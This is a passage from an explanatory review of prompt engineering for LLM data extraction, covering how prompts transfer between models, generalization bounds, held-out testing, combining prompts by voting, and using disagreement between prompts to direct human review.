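Other results are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) moved optimized prompts between models that solve chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt that most helped the model it was optimized for made five of the seven other models worse.

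A gain may also come from fixing a fault that other models don't have. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) raised a Gemma-4 model's relation extraction F1 from 0.04 to 0.70 by revising the prompt and matching answers more leniently. With the simple prompt, a program could not parse 98 percent of the model's answers. The same changes altered three other models' F1 by at most 0.011, and Jourlin concludes that the new prompt had mainly repaired Gemma's output format.

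A single word can have opposite effects on different models. In the software study, the word "directly" in the prompt made GPT-4o mini more precise. With the same prompt and no examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rejected almost every pair and had an F2 of 0.07. A prompt without that word, developed for the Llama model, reached 0.40. The difference disappeared when the prompts included two worked examples.

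### What generalization bounds promise

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee about how far a prompt's true error can exceed its error on the tuning data. In a common form, simplified for a single chosen prompt, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

true error ≤ observed error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ))/(2m)]

Here m is the number of examples, and P is a probability assigned to the prompt before anyone looks at the data. A team choosing among 20 prompts written in advance can give each a P of 1/20, so ln(1/P) is 3.0. With 50 examples and δ = 0.1, the added term is 0.30. This is much larger than the average inflation of 0.066 because the guarantee has to hold for nearly every sample the team might have drawn, whatever the data look like.

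An automatic optimizer can write almost any prompt, so P has to cover all of them. One solution is to use the probabilities a language model assigns to prompts as P. Short, natural prompts then get a higher probability, and so a smaller penalty, than long, unusual ones. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this on classifying online comments as hate speech or not. When the language model was first given a short description of the task, the penalty, ln(1/P), was 17.4 for the prompt "Is this hate speech?" and 83.3 for a much longer prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. With 200 examples and δ = 0.1, the formula above would add 0.25 to the short prompt's error and 0.48 to the long one's.

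The long prompt made fewer errors on the tuning data (8.7 percent against 13.1) but more on the test data (14.1 percent against 11.2). The theory predicts this pattern for a prompt that fits its tuning data too closely, but the difference on the test data was within the margin of error.

Using a related formula and at most about 300 examples, Madras and colleagues could guarantee at best that the error would not exceed 46.8 percent. The measured error was 11.2 percent. They acknowledge that the bound is too loose to be practical by itself, though many bounds for large neural networks exceed 100 percent and are therefore uninformative. They report that earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues (2023) obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the true error, but with far more data.

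Even a tight bound would only account for the luck of which examples were sampled, because the mathematics assumes that the tuning examples and all future ones are independent draws from the same source. A hospital that tunes a prompt on its own letters could get a guarantee for more of its own letters, annotated by the same rules, but not for another hospital's letters, a new guideline or next year's form. These bounds are also on the average error per example, so they do not apply directly to F1 on an open list.

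### Testing on the documents that matter

The reliable test is to score the finished prompt once on documents that come from the setting where the team will use it and that nobody has used to write, revise or choose it. Annotators should label these documents by the same rules that the team wants the output to follow. If the team reads the errors, edits the prompt and scores it again on the same documents, those documents have become tuning data, and the second score may be inflated like any other score on tuning data. Repeated runs are fine if the team plans them beforehand and reports their average.

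With 100 such documents and a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error is about ±0.05. That is small enough to detect a drop like GPT-3.5's 0.10, but too large to tell two good prompts apart. Running the old prompt on the same documents helps to compare the two, because the same letters are hard for both prompts and that difficulty largely cancels out in the difference between their scores.

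When a prompt scores lower on a new dataset, testing it on unused documents from the original source helps show why. Suppose a prompt has an F1 of 0.80 on the documents used to tune it, 0.75 on new letters from the same hospital and 0.62 on letters from a second hospital. The first drop of 0.05 reflects luck and overfitting, while the further drop of 0.13 comes from different texts or different annotation rules. To separate these two causes, annotators can relabel the second hospital's letters using the first hospital's guideline. If F1 rises to 0.73, most of the further drop came from the rules, and the team should rewrite the prompt's definitions and replace its worked examples. If F1 stays near 0.62, most of it came from the letters themselves, and the team needs to tune the prompt on letters of that kind.

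## Combining several prompts and using their disagreement

A team can run several prompts and combine their outputs. It can keep every item that any prompt returned (the union), only the items that all of them returned (the intersection), or the items that more than half returned (a majority vote). Comparing the outputs also shows which items only some prompts returned, so a person can check those first.

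### Union, intersection and majority vote

The old and revised prompts from the invented ledger, with 100 gold items, show the trade-off:

| Output kept | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Revised prompt | 64 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Intersection | 52 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Union | 72 | 49 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

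Neither the union nor the intersection beats the revised prompt's F1. The prompts disagree on 60 items, each returned by only one prompt, and a third of these are correct. Adding items to the intersection raises its F1 only if the share that is correct exceeds half that F1. A third is just above this threshold, so including the disputed items barely changes the score. The choice between union and intersection should depend on whether missed items or false ones are more harmful. A hospital looking for drug allergies may prefer the union, because a missed allergy is worse than a false one that a nurse can rule out.

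A third prompt can settle the disagreements by majority vote, which keeps the 61 items that the first two prompts both return and adds any disputed item that the third also returns. If the third prompt returns 12 of the 20 correct disputed items and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, F1 rises to 0.70. If it returns 30 percent of each, F1 stays at 0.65.

### When voting helps

Suppose each of three prompts returns a particular item with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least two return it is

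3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each of three prompts independently returns an item with probability p, a majority vote keeps the item with probability 0.90 when p is 0.8, 0.50 when p is 0.5 and 0.22 when p is 0.3. Voting therefore keeps items that prompts usually return and removes those they seldom return. It helps if p is above 0.5 for most correct items and below 0.5 for most errors. Voting does harm when the right answer is the less common one, which may be why *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

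Average recall does not show whether correct items meet this condition. Suppose three prompts each have a recall of 0.60. If every correct item has a p of 0.6, voting raises recall to 0.65. But if half of the items have a p of 1 and the other half have a p of 0.2, voting lowers recall to 0.55. The ledger looks more like the second case, because the old and revised prompts share 52 correct items. Two prompts would share 52 on average in the second case, but only 36 in the first.

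Voting also requires the prompts' errors to be at least partly independent. If three prompts each make a given error with probability 0.3, a majority vote keeps it 22 percent of the time when the prompts err independently. If they always make the error together, the vote keeps it 30 percent of the time, which is no better than using a single prompt. In the phenotype study, five runs of one prompt shared a far larger proportion of their correct codes than of their errors, so voting should remove many errors there, but not the few that appeared under all seven prompts.

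### A test with three prompts

In *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction*, Zhao and Wang (2026) combined three prompts to extract 12 types of entity and six types of relation from texts about crops such as millet and buckwheat. The strict prompt emphasised the usual pairs of entity types for each relation, the relaxed one allowed any pair, and the balanced one listed common pairs as examples. All three used the same schema and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

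The score combines F1, precision and recall, and gives relations more weight than entities. These are the results on 100 development documents:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 0.427 |
| Balanced prompt | 0.395 |
| Relaxed prompt | 0.386 |
| All three, merged | 0.438 |
| With worked examples from similar documents | 0.480 |
| With 60 runs per prompt and a majority vote | 0.521 |

Merging the three prompts added only 0.011 to the best prompt's score. This may be noise, because the score varied with a standard deviation of 0.016 when Zhao and Wang later drew random sets of three runs, one per prompt. Worked examples added 0.042, and repeated voting added another 0.041. The gains from voting levelled off at about 45 runs per document, where the average score was 0.520, so the other 135 runs added almost nothing.

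Zhao and Wang write that varying the prompts and the examples makes errors independent, but they did not measure how many errors the runs shared. They also did not try 180 runs of the strict prompt alone. Because each run received a different random selection of worked examples, using three prompts may have contributed little to the large gain from voting.

### Voting across models

A panel of models can do worse than its best member. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, gave eight models the same instructions for finding entities such as diseases, chemicals and genes in biomedical texts. The results below cover 2,000 documents from four datasets:

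| Items kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Returned by GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Returned by any of the eight models | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Returned by at least two | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Returned by at least four | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Returned by all eight | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Many correct items could not get enough votes because the six other models each found only 28 to 43 percent of the gold items. Combining the two strongest models improved the score by less than 0.01 over GPT-5.5 alone.

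Jourlin tested voting in a system that builds and uses knowledge graphs, but only for answering questions that require combining several facts, not for extraction. On 500 questions, a vote among a small fine-tuned model and eight others got 44.6 percent right, while the model Phi-4 alone got 46.2 percent. Taking the most common of three answers from Phi-4 raised its score to 48.2 percent. The margins of error are about 4 points, so neither difference is clear.

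*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports better results. Seven models judged whether ten papers on brain organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues, met 23 reporting criteria. Two scientists judged the same papers and agreed on 79 percent of the answers. On those answers, a majority vote of five runs of one model matched the scientists 89.2 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five different models matched them 93.3 percent.

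Each of the five models used a prompt it had written itself, so the panel combined five prompts as well as five models. The 4-point gain could come from using different models or different prompts. Excluding the answers the scientists disagreed on also removed many of the hardest cases.

### Prompts that models write themselves

A team that wants several prompts can ask models to write them. Romanov and colleagues tested this on papers about how strongly calcium binds to a heart protein. The models had to extract the measured values along with details such as temperature and measurement method. Each model wrote three prompts, merged them into one, and ran the merged prompt five times on eight papers.

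The abstract describes the self-written prompts as "almost as effective" as the expert's, but this fits only two of the seven models. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 90.3 percent, and Claude Opus's fell 4.8 points to 85.5 percent. The other five reached only 58 to 75 percent. Gemini lost 32.5 points, perhaps because it did not run the web searches it was supposed to do before writing its prompts.

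The largest average loss was 27.5 points, for the measurement method. The expert's prompt gave more explicit instructions for interpreting it. Merging three prompts brought each model's prompt closer to the expert's, but closeness was only weakly related to accuracy (rank correlation 0.36, not statistically significant). Romanov and colleagues did not run the unmerged prompts on the papers, so it is unclear whether merging improved extraction.

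### Weighting the votes

A label model gives more weight to sources that seem more accurate. It estimates their accuracy from how often they agree, without a gold standard. In a simple version, three sources answer a yes/no question, make independent errors, and are equally accurate on both answers. If source i is right with probability aᵢ, let sᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. For two sources, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate is then

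Dᵢⱼ = sᵢ × sⱼ

and so s₁² = D₁₂ × D₁₃/D₂₃. Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of cases, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The values of D are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so s₁ is 0.8 and source 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the others. With the usual weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), source 1 counts for almost as much as the other two together.

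The method fails when sources share errors. Suppose sources 1 and 2 are two prompts on the same model that always give the same answer and are right 70 percent of the time. Source 3 is an independent record, right 90 percent of the time. The formula estimates that the prompts are 100 percent accurate and the record only 66 percent, because it treats the prompts' agreement as evidence that both are right.

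Murin used a label model called Snorkel to choose which of the three discharge-summary prompts to run on all 331,793 notes. Each prompt supplied one vote for each of 32 possible findings, 96 in total. The other sources were 15 rules based on billing codes and eight text patterns, which could only vote for a finding or abstain. Prompt A agreed best with the combined result, but Murin acknowledges that this is circular because prompt A's votes helped produce that result. The choice of prompt A is therefore weak evidence that it was the most accurate. The agreement between prompts reported earlier does not depend on the label model.

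### Estimating what every prompt missed

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspection by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on a computer-checked mathematical proof.

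The same calculation works for two prompts. In the ledger, the old prompt found 52 of the 64 correct items that the revised prompt found, or 81 percent. If it also found 81 percent of all the correct items, its 60 correct items imply a total of

60 × 64/52 ≈ 74

An equivalent calculation uses only the three counts listed in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017): the number of items found by the first prompt alone, by the second alone, and by both. It estimates that both prompts missed 8 × 12/52, or about two, items, but the true number is 28.

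The estimate is too low because it assumes that the two prompts find items independently. In practice, both prompts find the easy items, so their overlap is high even though they miss many hard ones. The Chapman estimate, which corrects for small samples, also gives 74, so the problem is not the sample size. A second source that works differently, such as a dictionary program or a human reader, might come closer to meeting the assumption.

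Incorrect items, by contrast, raise the estimate. Without a gold standard, the team would have lists of 90 and 92 items with 61 in common, which give an estimate of 136. If one list were complete and free of errors, the estimate would equal the true total divided by the other list's precision, so a precision of 0.70 would make it about 1.4 times the true total. The team therefore needs to check the returned items before using the method. Even then, the estimate is probably a minimum, so it can't show that little is missing.

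### Using disagreement to choose items for review

Disagreement between prompts can be more useful for directing human review than for automatic voting. In the ledger, 85 percent of the shared items are correct, compared with 33 percent of the disputed ones. If a reviewer judged all 60 disputed items correctly, the final list would have 72 correct items and nine wrong ones. F1 would be 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the revised prompt alone. The reviewer would still not see the nine shared errors or the 28 items that both prompts missed.

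Romanov and colleagues found a similar pattern across five runs of the same model and prompt. When all five runs gave the same answer about a reporting criterion, it matched the scientists' answer 93.2 percent of the time. That rate fell to 65.0 percent when the runs split four to one, and to 55.2 percent when they split three to two.

Reviewing only the answers on which runs disagree would still catch only about half of the errors. Claude Opus 4.7's runs were unanimous on 87 percent of the criteria. At the error rates above, 1,000 answers would include about 59 errors among the 870 unanimous ones and 52 among the other 130. Reviewing those 130 would catch far more errors than reviewing 130 chosen at random, but the unanimous answers also need some checking. This calculation is rough because the error rates are averages over seven models.

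Other evidence is less favourable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students each ran models 50 times per question on difficult science and mathematics problems. The share of runs that gave the most common answer correlated only weakly or moderately with whether that answer was right (rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59). On the science questions, in 77 percent of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of runs, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong.

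The students wrote their own prompts, so Ding's results also show how often errors persist when the wording changes. On 28 percent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tried the question, though often only two or three students had tried it. The questions were hard and multiple-choice, and the model is an older one, so agreement between prompts is probably a better sign of accuracy when the answer is stated in the text.

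But models can share errors in extraction too. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were 32.4 and 37.4 percent accurate at classifying the authors' disciplines in detail, yet they agreed on 49.4 percent of papers. Both can have been right on at most 32.4 percent, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 17 percent. Disagreement still helped identify the hardest field to extract, which had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest agreement.

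Jourlin found mixed evidence that agreement indicates a correct answer. On 181 questions that a smaller model had always got wrong, answers with at least 80 percent agreement were right less often (21 percent) than answers with 40 to 80 percent agreement (31 percent). On the full set of 500 questions, sending those on which Phi-4 disagreed with itself to a second model gave an accuracy of 55.2 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for sending the same number at random. The lower accuracy at high agreement on the 181 questions may come partly from selecting only hard ones, where a model's usual answer is more likely to be wrong.

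Knowing which models agree can be more useful than knowing how many do. Cao and colleagues measured how well different signals ranked correct items above wrong ones, using a score that is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. The number of votes scored 0.753, and the pattern of which models had voted scored 0.864. A program that also used features such as the item's length and type scored 0.910. At a precision of about 0.94, the program accepted 1,340 items, while requiring all eight votes accepted 293 items at a precision of 0.95. But the program had to learn from annotated documents, and it did not reliably meet its precision targets on new datasets.

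A team without annotations can require a value to pass other checks as well as agreement. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a system that labels a number "high confidence" only if every repeated extraction returned it, the source clearly refers to the right group of patients, and the model did not have to calculate or infer anything. The other checks should filter out some values that the model repeatedly misattributes.

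### The cost compared with other improvements

Running three prompts costs about three times as much as running one, and people then have to review the disagreements. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, two language models disagreed about whether a study contained a particular piece of information in 1,521 of 15,998 cases, or 9.5 percent. At one minute per case, a person would need about 25 hours to check the disagreements, compared with about 267 hours to check all 15,998 cases.

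One run of a better model can be cheaper and more accurate than a majority vote over five runs of a weaker one. With the expert's prompt, GPT-5.5's worst run in the calcium study was 94.1 percent accurate, while the best five-run majority from any other model was 93.0 percent. Voting helped weaker models more. Kimi K2.6 rose from an average of 82.5 percent per run to 89.0 percent by majority, a gain of 6.5 points, while GPT-5.5 gained 1 point and Gemini lost 0.2. These accuracies cover only the expected values. Unwanted rows were not counted as errors, and even GPT-5.5 returned 2.7 of them for every expected row.

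Clearer definitions and examples add far fewer model calls than voting does. When Knap and colleagues revised their instructions, the model's accuracy on categories rose by 18 points, although the gold standard changed too. In the crop study, worked examples helped about as much as repeated voting. Jourlin estimates that the vote with eight added models cost about 50 times as much as running Phi-4 once, for no gain.

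A sensible order is to clarify the definitions, add examples, try the best model available, and only then consider voting. If privacy rules limit a hospital to a small model on its own computers, voting may be more useful. Running a second prompt on a sample of documents is worthwhile in any case, because the disagreements can show which definitions need revising.

### What a study should report

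A study should print every prompt it tried and explain how it chose the final one, because the best of 20 scores is partly luck. The same applies to voting rules. Zhao and Wang kept their planned threshold of 91 votes out of 180, which scored 0.521, although a threshold of 100 would have scored 0.529 on the same documents.

To interpret a difference between two prompts' answers, we need to know how often a single prompt gives the same answer when it is run again. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, had three models extract data from 36 sepsis trials in three sessions, weeks apart. Answers about patients and methods matched across sessions 76 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 45 to 66 percent for answers about clinical outcomes. The researchers did not control the model version or the temperature,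 so the differences between sessions could come from random variation or from updates to the models.

A study should report how many correct and how many incorrect items overlap between each pair of prompts, and between two runs of each prompt. It should also state its matching rule and how it treated outputs that a program could not parse.

The exact model version matters as much as the prompt. For the test of self-written prompts, Romanov and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.8 in their results but Opus 4.7 in their methods, so readers cannot tell which model produced the figures. Murin gives dated versions, such as gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17, and recommends using one version throughout a project and repeating the agreement checks whenever it changes.
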